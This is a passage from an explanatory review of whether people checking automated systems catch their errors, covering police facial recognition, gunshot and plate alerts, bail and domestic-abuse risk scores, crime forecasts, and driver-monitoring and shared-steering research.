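The account leaves out how many true alerts officers dismissed. Ten of the 2,077 alerts were false, so by the earlier formula for overrides, the visual check reduces errors only if officers are more than 200 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one. If they dismissed four false alerts and five true ones, the check added more errors than it removed.

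If missing a wanted person is worse than delaying an innocent one for five minutes, officers should stop nearly everyone the software flags and correct its mistakes by talking to the people they stop. This works only if the conversations are short and officers believe what people tell them.

In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station as he returned from a shift with an anti-knife-crime charity. *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (Ball, 2026) reports that facial recognition software had confused him with his brother, whom police wanted for a serious assault. Comparing pictures may not help much when two brothers look alike, but the officers had enough other evidence to correct the error. South West Londoner reports that Thompson showed them several identity documents, and that they still held him for 30 minutes, demanded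 his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him.

Such stops may also affect some racial groups more than others. Eight of the ten people in the Met's figures were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

### When most alerts were wrong

Fussey and Murray (2019), in their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, analysed 42 alerts from six trials they had observed. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to act on the other 26. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 had been wrongly matched.

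If all 16 rejected alerts were false, the officers caught about half of the false ones. That was better than acting on every alert, but it was easy to achieve because nearly four in five of the alerts with a known outcome would have been false. Even an officer who decided each one by coin toss would have removed more errors than she added.

Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of stopping people, which undermined the comparison officers were supposed to make first. After an alert, an officer may feel that she needs a reason to let a stranger walk on, when normally she would need one to stop him.

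Fussey, Davies and Innes (2021) studied police trials of facial recognition in London and South Wales. Officers tended to agree with the software, according to Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials*. In one set of trials, officers judged between 33% and 100% of alerts credible, depending on the date, but the share that proved correct never exceeded 44% and was zero on two dates. A higher similarity score made officers more likely to assume the software was right. Yet some officers began to discount alerts after seeing a false one.

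The study also found that officers influence the results well before an alert, by choosing who goes on the watchlist, where to put the camera and how high to set the threshold. One operation targeted pickpockets who were most active after dusk, but officers ran it during the day because the camera needed light. Fussey and his co-authors therefore prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition. An officer's choice of watchlist or threshold can cause a false alert that a colleague then has to catch, so the machine's part in a stop is hard to separate from the officers' part.

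According to South West Londoner, 87.5% of the Met's alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56% in 2025. The 2020 figure seems to come from only eight alerts, but the improvement since the trials is very large. Officers used to have good reason to doubt most alerts, but now one may handle about 200 before a false one appears. The baggage-search experiments suggest that people miss more errors when errors are rare. Practice with false alerts might help. But the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, found that the Met doesn't refresh its live facial recognition training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

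### The roofer on the watchlist

In October 2025, Met officers arrested Colin McMahon, a 59-year-old roofer, near a facial recognition van on Harlesden High Street in north-west London. They accused him of stealing goods worth £300 from Ikea eight months earlier. *Police slammed for 'Orwellian overreach'* (Starkey, 2026) reports that he was running an Alcoholics Anonymous meeting ten miles away at the time of the theft. Police held him for 24 hours, according to Big Brother Watch, and magistrates acquitted him in early 2026.

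The live camera may not have been at fault in McMahon's case, although press reports blamed it. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in 2025, and the force maintains that no false alert has led to an arrest. It apparently doesn't count McMahon's alert as false, and its statement on his case concerned retrospective facial recognition. It is plausible that a retrospective search wrongly linked his photograph to the theft, someone then put him on the watchlist, and the camera correctly recognised him months later. Neither the force nor the press reports confirm this.

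If that is what happened, the officer who checked the alert saw two pictures of the same man, and his name would have matched as well. Even a careful officer would have concluded that she had found the person on her list.

Other people could still have prevented the arrest or cut the case short. The first was whoever compared the shop's footage with McMahon's photograph. Eurasia Review suggests asking what evidence would remain without the software's suggestion. The court documents mention "the same glasses", similar features, a skinny build and similar white shoes. These are all resemblances, and white shoes are common. Somebody then had to decide that the match justified putting McMahon on a watchlist.

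The officers in Harlesden could have asked McMahon where he had been on the day of the theft, though few people can immediately say where they were on a day eight months earlier. Once he was in custody, officers had more time to phone people who had been at the meeting. They could also have compared his walk with the footage, since he said the thief moved differently and was thinner. Somebody then decided to take the case to court, where the magistrates corrected the error months after the arrest.

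The Met could count a case like this as a true alert that led to an arrest, because "true" means only that the passer-by was the person on the watchlist. Big Brother Watch has called on the police to disclose how many innocent people they have put on watchlists, a number that can't be worked out from the false-alert figures.

### Gunshots, fireworks and a one-minute review

In gunshot detection, the first person to check an alert works in a company's office. ShotSpotter, a system that the American company SoundThinking sells to police, uses microphones on roofs and lampposts. When several microphones pick up a bang, software works out the location from the differences in arrival time and classifies the sound. A company reviewer then listens to the recording, looks at the waveform and accepts or changes the classification. The company aims to alert the police within 60 seconds, including the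 time for this review.

*Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (Burke and Tarm, 2023), an Associated Press report, described the company's instructions to its reviewers. One sign of gunfire was a sound pattern shaped like a sideways Christmas tree. The reviewers could overrule the software in either direction. They can therefore catch a real gunshot that the software has labelled a firework, whereas an officer who sees only face alerts can't catch a face the software missed. Reviewers can also cause a false alert by relabelling a firework as gunfire.

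A Chicago murder case shows why such a reversal is hard to judge. In 2020, ShotSpotter's software first classified a loud noise as a firework, and a reviewer changed it to a gunshot. Prosecutors charged Michael Williams with killing a man he had given a lift to. Williams said someone in another car had fired the shot. He spent nearly a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence. The reviewer may well have been right about the sound, since someone did shoot the passenger, but classifying it correctly would not show who fired.

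Police officers who respond to an alert usually can't tell whether it was false. An audit by New York City's comptroller (2024) found that police responded to 940 ShotSpotter alerts in June 2023. They confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Some unconfirmed alerts may be real, because a shooting can leave no casings or witnesses, so the share of false alerts was between 5% and 87%. Even an exact figure would leave out the gunshots that reviewers dismissed without sending an alert.

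A false alert can be dangerous because officers respond expecting somebody with a gun. In January 2024, a Chicago police officer responding to a ShotSpotter alert fired at a boy who turned out to be setting off fireworks. Nobody was hurt.

### A crisp packet and a cancelled alert

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a crisp packet for a gun. Taki Allen, 16, had been eating the crisps after football practice. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school district's security staff within seconds, according to the company.

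The security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it because they saw no weapon. According to the principal's letter to parents, she contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police for support. She had not realised that the alert had been cancelled. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed Allen and searched him, but found no weapon.

The first reviewers failed to stop the false alert. The second reviewers correctly overruled it, but their decision didn't reach the people who acted. Their override resembles the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues describe, except that the cancel button did work in the system but didn't stop the police. Omnilert called the detection a false positive but said the process had worked as intended, because it was meant to get a human to verify the image quickly. One incident can't show how often Omnilert's reviewers forward alerts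 about harmless objects or reject alerts about real guns.

### The wrong plate, or the right plate and the wrong record

Number-plate readers should be the easiest of these systems to check. A camera on a pole or patrol car photographs a plate, software reads the characters, and an officer gets an alert if they match an entry on a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. The officer can compare the actual plate with the listed one in a few seconds, and this takes no special talent, unlike comparing faces.

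In 2009, a license plate reader in San Francisco misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate. It was dark and the photograph was blurred, so the officers in the camera car couldn't read the plate. They asked a dispatcher to check the number, and the dispatcher confirmed that it belonged to a stolen vehicle. The stolen vehicle was a grey GMC truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. A sergeant stopped her without checking her plate himself, and officers held her at gunpoint and handcuffed her. The dispatcher's check couldn't catch the error because the dispatcher looked up the misread number.

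In other cases the plate reader gets the plate right but the match is still wrong. Police in Aurora, Colorado, drew their guns on Brittney Gilliam in 2020 and made the children in her car lie face down on the ground. Her plate had the same number as a stolen motorcycle's from Montana. Two years earlier, California deputies held the privacy campaigner Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint in a rental car. Police had recovered the car after a theft, but it was still on the list of stolen vehicles. Comparing the vehicle with the record would have exposed the error in Aurora. In Hofer's case the plate and the car both matched, so the officers would have needed a newer record to spot the error.

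Potts (2018) reported in *Police Chief* magazine that more than a third of the alerts in a license plate reader trial in Vallejo, California, were misreads. With an error rate that high, an officer who checks the car's plate against the alert before turning on her siren would remove many false alerts and lose very few true ones. But the figure doesn't measure how many of the misreads officers caught before they stopped a car.

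## Are police and judges right when they override a risk score or a crime forecast?

In the American city where researchers have examined bail overrides most closely, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Judges' overrides are the best measured in criminal justice because courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and court records show what many defendants did next. Almost no one has evaluated police officers' overrides in the same way.

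### What a risk score predicts

A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do something that the authorities will later record. In bail decisions, this usually means missing a court date or getting arrested again before trial. One common American tool, the Public Safety Assessment, calculates its scores from a defendant's age and nine facts about his criminal history. A separate rule then turns the scores into a recommendation, such as release or cash bail. A judge can therefore accept the score but reject the recommendation if she would tolerate more or less risk than the people who wrote the rule.

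Most of these tools are simple and not very accurate. Given one defendant who would go on to misbehave and one who wouldn't, six pretrial tools picked out the riskier one between 64% and 73% of the time, according to research reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). That leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to do better.

### The outcome nobody sees

When a judge jails a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether he would have behaved. The same problem arises when police protect a possible victim. If an officer sends extra patrols to a woman with a low risk score and her former husband stays away, nobody can tell whether the patrols deterred him or he was never going to come.

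Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that every jailed defendant would have behaved well if released, or that every one would have behaved badly.

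### What lenient judges reveal about strict ones

About 60 judges took turns at the city's bail court, which ran day and night. A defendant's judge depended mostly on when the police arrested him, so judges on similar shifts saw similar people. This makes it possible to estimate what would have happened if the people a strict judge jailed had been released.

Suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants. The strict one releases 80, of whom 12 misbehave. The lenient one releases all 100, of whom 15 misbehave. About three of the 20 defendants the strict judge detained would probably have misbehaved if released, though nobody can tell which three.

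No judge released everybody at every level of risk, so Angelova and colleagues had to extrapolate. For defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who misbehaved, then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for different scores to estimate how much misconduct to expect if the algorithm released the safest 70% of defendants, 80%, and so on.

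They then compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If a judge releases 75% of defendants, the algorithm is set to release 75% too. A strict judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm therefore does no better or worse than it does. The comparison measures how well she can tell risky defendants from safe ones, not how strict she is.

### Nine judges in ten

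The data cover 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended jailing and jailed 12% of those it recommended releasing.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, meaning that if it had released the same share of defendants as they did, fewer of those released would have misbehaved. This doesn't mean that 90% of the judges' overrides were wrong. On average, judges' choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, in a city where about 16% of released defendants misbehaved.

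Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. That figure is much less certain than the 90%. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

Releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate from 15.9% of released defendants to an estimated 14.7%, but the total number who misbehaved would have risen. Out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 830, of whom about 132 misbehaved. If they had released all 1,000, about 147 would have misbehaved, which is 15 more, and 170 fewer people would have been in jail. On these figures, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released, so judges were jailing people who were safer than the ones they let go. The estimate is rough, but if the judges' overrides were useful, the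 people they jailed should have been the riskier group.

Similar research in another setting suggests that one likely cause is that judges give too much weight to the current charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%. The judges often released high-risk defendants arrested for something minor, and treated low-risk ones as dangerous if the charge was serious. A computer model trained to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, probably because it copied their general approach without their day-to-day inconsistency.

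### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain this, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second half. The better judges were at least as likely as the others to override the algorithm, and the defendants for whom they did so looked similar on paper to those for whom other judges did. They apparently made better use of facts that the algorithm didn't include.

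Judges in this court usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. It gave the score, the charges, the defendant's address and sometimes a warning that he posed a threat to a victim. Weaker judges gave too little weight to such warnings and too much to an address in another state, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also overreacted after hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, jailing more low-risk defendants who had nothing to do with it.

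In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones placed more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges were also more likely to order treatment or counselling than to demand money.

The better judges would be hard to pick in advance. Experience, sex, race, party and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but that result only just reached statistical significance. If eight characteristics had no relation to how well judges did, at least one would still reach significance by chance about a third of the time.

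Judges may also override recommendations for reasons that have little to do with the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. A recommendation can also make a lenient decision easier to defend, because the judge can say she followed the advice if the defendant later commits a crime. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

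### A judge who was better than the score

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a randomised trial gave nearly the opposite result. The county's judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in only a random half of cases. The judge could release people without payment or set cash bail, which doesn't always mean jail because some people pay it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

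Randomisation offers another way around the unseen outcomes, because both halves should contain about the same number of people who would commit a new crime if released without bail. Suppose 100 such people are released without bail in one half and only 90 in the other. The judge must have set cash bail for about ten more of them in the second half. This gives the difference in errors between the two halves, even though the total number of errors remains unknown.

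The score made no measurable difference to the judge's accuracy, and it changed few decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the score agreed:

| | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge's decisions matched the score in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it. Seeing the score raised agreement by less than six percentage points. High agreement is poor evidence that a person is deferring to a machine, because the person might have made the same decision without it.

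If the score alone had decided, more people would have had to pay bail unnecessarily. Following it would have meant cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. The judge's decisions were clearly better for anyone who considers unnecessary bail at least 1.78 times as bad as failing to set bail for someone who then commits a crime. For anyone who gives unnecessary bail less weight than that, the data don't show whether the judge or the score was better.

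The Wisconsin result conflicts less with the mid-Atlantic study than it seems to. Greiner, who helped run the Wisconsin trial, thought the algorithm "had been set to be too harsh", according to Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). A judge can correct that by being more lenient in general, without knowing anything more about a particular defendant. Angelova and colleagues removed this advantage by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin trial also involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

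### Overrides with a different purpose

A judge can override a score to pursue a goal that the score doesn't measure. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges have wider aims, such as fitting the punishment to the crime.

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring nonviolent offenders so that courts could keep low-risk ones out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019) found that judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations for an alternative to prison or jail. The score still had some influence, since offenders who narrowly qualified for a recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who narrowly missed one. But there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

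Many of the overrides favoured young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of further crime, so young offenders got high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Young offenders' chance of incarceration rose by four percentage points relative to older offenders, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation.

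Counting those overrides as errors would hold judges to a goal they didn't share. A judge who spares a 19-year-old prison may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think imprisoning him is unjust. Discretion also allows less defensible choices. In the courts where the scores had the most influence, judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with high-scoring black ones.

Some judges barely use risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing tool introduced in 2020. A tool that judges ignore has little effect on sentences, whether or not it is accurate.

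### A score that police can only raise

The best-known police risk score is probably Spain's VioGén, which the interior ministry launched in 2007 to protect women from violent partners and former partners. When a woman reports abuse, an officer fills in a form with about 35 questions about topics such as threats, weapons and jealousy. The software then assigns a risk level, which determines how much protection the police offer, from occasional phone calls to constant guarding. For most of its history, the system had five levels, from negligible to extreme.

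Officers who disagree with the software may raise a woman's risk level but not lower it. They have the opposite power over face-recognition alerts, which they can dismiss but can't create. They can get protection for a woman whom the software wrongly rated as safe, but they can't free up patrols by correcting a score that is too high. The rule makes sense if a missed attack is far worse than unnecessary protection. It also means that a harmful override can waste police time but can't take protection away from anyone.

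Officers rarely use this power, keeping the software's result about 95% of the time, according to the Eticas Foundation's external audit of VioGén (2022). The audit takes this as a sign that the system is largely automatic in practice. It might be, but the Wisconsin judge's figures are a reason for caution, because officers might have chosen the same level for many of these women without the software. Officers also influence the score through how they fill in the form.

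Some of the accepted scores were far too low. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén rated her risk as low, the officer accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The article also reports a review of 98 women who were killed after going through the system, 55 of whom had been rated at negligible or low risk.

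The 98 cases show that an officer who could spot which low scores are wrong might save lives. The software may still miss fewer than half of the women in mortal danger, because protection may have saved others with high scores, who wouldn't be among the 98. The 95% figure doesn't show how often officers correct scores that are too low. To find out, researchers would need to compare what happened to women whose level an officer raised with what happened to similar women whose level stayed the same.

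In 2025, Spain introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which removed the "negligible" risk level. Every woman who reports abuse now starts with at least a "low" rating. This guarantees some follow-up even if the officer accepts the software's rating without much thought, but it doesn't help the officer notice when "low" should be "high".

### Officers' own judgment in Manchester and Durham

The case for officers overriding such scores more often depends partly on how good their own assessments are. In England, officers attending a domestic-abuse call have typically asked the victim 27 standard questions, then graded the risk themselves as standard, medium or high. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) examined these grades in Greater Manchester.

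The officers' grades were less accurate than a rule based only on the overall rate of repeat violence. When officers predicted that a victim would be safe, they were wrong about as often as that rule. A machine-learning model did better when given the answers to the same questions, at least if missing an attack is worse than a false alarm. It did better still with two years of criminal history, and once it had those records, the victims' answers added little.

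This weakens the idea that officers learn something at the scene that a computer lacks. But the questionnaire can't capture everything, and an officer may notice a victim's fear without writing it down. High-risk grades also bring extra help, and when that help works, a correct warning may look like a false alarm. Because the officers never saw the model's predictions, the study also can't show how good their overrides would be.

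Durham Constabulary tried giving custody officers risk forecasts from a tool called HART, which used 34 predictors, most of them about a suspect's criminal past. Suspects with a moderate score could qualify for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution, but an officer still made the decision. The designers made the tool cautious by treating a dangerous suspect labelled low risk as a much worse error than a harmless one labelled high risk.

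*Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) describes an obvious reason to override HART, Durham police's risk assessment tool, which relied on the force's own records. A man with a dozen arrests in a neighbouring county could look like a first offender to the tool, while a custody officer could find his record on the national police computer. In early comparisons, officers and HART agreed on the risk category in only a little over half of cases. The disagreements could include many correct overrides and many harmful ones, but the force has since stopped using the tool without any published count of either.

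### Advice that officers already agreed with

An experiment with 124 Dutch police officers suggests that officers trust and follow advice more when it matches their intuitive judgment than when it goes against it. In *'Just Like I Thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed the officers both kinds of recommendation from a realistic mock system. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to the officers' trust.

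Officers like these won't follow a machine blindly, so they may catch many of its errors. But advice can improve a decision only if it changes the person's mind. Officers who accept it only when they already agree will decide roughly as they would have without it, and with more confidence. This does little harm if they judge risk well, but the machine can't help them much if they judge it as poorly as the Manchester results suggest.

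### Where to send the patrol car

A crime forecast covers places rather than people. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm with professional crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm and the analysts each mapped small areas where crime seemed likely. In Los Angeles, patrols received either the algorithm's map or the analyst's, chosen at random each day.

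The areas chosen by the algorithm contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those chosen by the analysts. Patrols in the algorithm's areas reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols in the analysts' areas had no statistically significant effect. Some of the researchers had a stake in PredPol, a company that sold the algorithm. However, random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss than an ordinary sales claim.

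The trial compared the algorithm alone with human analysts alone. It didn't test letting analysts correct the algorithm's choices, so it doesn't show that officers should never depart from the map. An analyst who knew that the police had arrested a prolific burglar that morning, for example, could sensibly have removed the burglar's street from the list.

Overrides of patrol forecasts are also unusually hard to evaluate, because most forecast areas have no crime on a given day. Sankin and Mattu (2023), writing for The Markup, checked 23,631 forecasts made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than 100 matched a crime of the predicted type that police later recorded. An officer who ignored every forecast would have seemed right more than 99% of the time, even if the forecast areas were several times as dangerous as the rest of the town.

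### When the records are wrong

The strongest objection to grading people against crime forecasts is that the forecasts rely on police records, which show where officers found crime, and that isn't always where it happened. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrol one of them twice as often. They will probably record more dealing there. If police use an algorithm trained on those records to assign patrols, they will send even more officers there and find even more dealing. An officer who went to the other neighbourhood would be correcting the forecast, but the decision would look like a mistake when judged by the records.

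Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, used drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to demonstrate the problem. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread across the city, but the forecasts concentrated on neighbourhoods where police already made many drug arrests. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

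The objection is weaker for the Los Angeles trial, which covered burglary and car crime. Police usually learn of these crimes from victims' reports rather than from patrols, but some victims don't call because they distrust the police.

Risk scores for individuals have a similar weakness. A tool that predicts arrest will give a higher score to someone who lives where police make more arrests, even if he is no more likely to commit a crime. If a judge discounts his score for that reason, later arrests may make her look wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore put more trust in outcomes that depend less on policing, such as whether a defendant turns up in court.

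Angelova and colleagues ran that test by counting only missed court dates. The results were similar, and most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Biased arrest records are therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

People also know things a score leaves out. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County used such knowledge well when their software malfunctioned, and the custody officers in Durham could look up records that HART lacked. But most of the bail judges also had extra information, in the report on their desk, and it made their decisions worse. An extra fact helps only if it is relevant to the risk and the person gives it the right weight. An out-of-state address doesn't meet those conditions, though a dozen arrests in the next county probably would.

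## Which changes make human checking more effective?

The best-supported change in driving is to let the car brake when the driver fails to, although this doesn't improve the driver's own checking. Cameras that track where drivers look and steering shared between driver and machine both seem promising, but there is less evidence for them. For police reviewers, the most useful changes are probably to require evidence that doesn't depend on the machine and to send reviewers fewer cases. Police forces have rarely tested such changes, so much of the evidence comes from fields such as radiology, fingerprint work and airport security.

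### Watching where the driver looks

A sensor in the steering wheel detects only that somebody is moving the wheel. A camera pointed at the driver's face shows roughly where she is looking, so the car can warn her when she looks away for too long. The warnings usually escalate. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in a 2020 Tesla. It starts with a grey icon and a flashing blue light, then adds a red icon and tones. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down and locks her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

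IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a test of escalating warnings in a Tesla that monitored drivers through its steering sensor rather than cameras. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot over a month and received 3,858 warnings. By the fourth week, the rate of escalated warnings had fallen by 64%. But the rate of first warnings had risen by 26%, and drivers spent more of the time around each warning looking away or doing something else. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel. The study had no group without warnings, so these drivers may still have been more attentive than they would otherwise have been.

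Drivers can't satisfy a monitoring camera by nudging the steering wheel, but a brief glance at the road may be enough. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in 2024 in which Fords with camera monitoring hit stationary cars, killing three people. In the last five seconds before the crash in San Antonio, the driver looked at the car's touchscreen for four seconds and at the road for a total of one second, in three short glances. Each glance restarted the countdown to the next warning. In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver had probably been holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators tried this in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

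Better rules could fix some of this. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, wants cars to warn a driver who has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and to reset the count only after she has looked at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before his crash, but he had also received two warnings in that time, so another might not have prevented it. The crashes in the Volvo experiment showed that even a perfect camera can't detect whether a driver understands that she has to act.

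The obvious drawback of driver monitoring is annoyance. In a survey of Subaru owners, *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, 4% had turned their camera system off, mostly because of annoyance or too many alerts. According to the survey, drivers who get many alerts are probably the ones who need them most.

Another cost is that cameras make it easier for carmakers to offer hands-free driving. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, studied Cadillac drivers whose car handed back the steering. They took 2.4 seconds to resume control if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. At 110 km/h, the difference is about 18 metres. (Drivers chose when to hold the wheel, so some of the difference may have other causes.)

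### Sharing the wheel

With shared steering, the driver and a motor both turn the same wheel, so the driver feels which way the motor is pushing. She can overpower it by gripping harder or let it steer by relaxing her grip, without a distinct handover of control.

Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compared this with two other arrangements in a simulator at the University of Michigan. In one, the machine steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the other, the driver steered until the machine took over to avoid a collision. Eleven people drove at 36 km/h along a road with ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the machine could not detect another two.

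| Share of obstacles hit | Both could detect it | Only the machine could | Only the driver could | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared steering | 0.5% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| Driver takes over | 2.5% | 6.1% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Machine takes over in an emergency | 1.5% | 28.8% | 0% | 6.7% |

Driving alone, people and the machine each hit the 20% of obstacles they couldn't detect. All three arrangements did much better. Emergency takeover did worst of the three because drivers often wouldn't let go of the wheel when the machine steered around something they couldn't see.

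For the obstacles in the first column, adding a second driver, human or machine, introduced new errors. Neither the drivers nor the machine hit any of these obstacles when driving alone, but together they hit nine out of 594.

Shared steering had the lowest total, but the overall differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant. Drivers also knew that the machine would miss two obstacles in every run of about 90 seconds. The experiment therefore can't show whether shared steering keeps people alert when the machine fails only once a month.

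Some cars let the driver adjust the steering without switching the automation off. This seems to make people more willing to step in. In a 2016 simulator study by Mok, Johns and colleagues, the car sometimes weaved within its lane. Nine out of ten drivers intervened if they could correct the steering briefly, compared with five out of ten if they had to switch off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars with cooperative steering were 40–48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. But survey answers may not match what drivers do on the road, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

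Shared control also makes the ride less comfortable, because a car that yields easily to the driver holds its lane less precisely. NTSB suggests this may be useful, since a driver who feels the imprecision is less likely to rely too much on the system. The benefit disappears if the driver can take her hands off the wheel. The Fords in both fatal crashes allowed small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any.

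### When the machine overrides the driver

Automatic emergency braking activates only when a crash is close. It avoids the problem with emergency steering in Michigan, which needed the driver to let go of the wheel.

The largest field study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government. It combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it, and the reduction was 55% for crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries. Newer braking systems worked better than older ones.

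These figures include the effect of the collision warning, because every car with emergency braking also had one. For crashes in which a car drifts off the road, the study could separate the effect of warnings from that of automatic steering. Lane-departure warnings alone made no significant difference to these crashes, while cars that also steered themselves back into the lane had 5.3% fewer. Cars with lane centring as well, the steering half of driver assistance (Level 2), had 4.4% fewer, so continuous steering added no clear benefit.

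Emergency braking is much less effective in other situations. The pedestrian version reduced crashes with pedestrians or cyclists by 8.5%. Neither Ford in the fatal crashes braked, probably because the system could not handle approaching a stationary car at motorway speed at night.

The main drawback is that the machine can override the driver harmfully by braking when there is no need. PARTS counted crashes in which the equipped car hit the car in front, so it would not count a crash in which the equipped car braked needlessly and was hit from behind. That leaves the net benefit somewhat uncertain, although a reduction of half is large enough to outweigh a good many such crashes.

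### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who records her own judgment before seeing the machine's answer can't simply copy it. Once she sees the answer, she can decide whether to change hers. This ought to preserve some of the correct judgments that people gave up in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. They probably caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers. In the knee-scan data that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the radiologists also answered first, and they stuck to their wrong answers as well as their right ones.

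This remedy therefore suits cases where a missed error is much worse than a harmful override, such as an arrest based on a face match. It also takes longer, because the reviewer must do the whole task herself every time.

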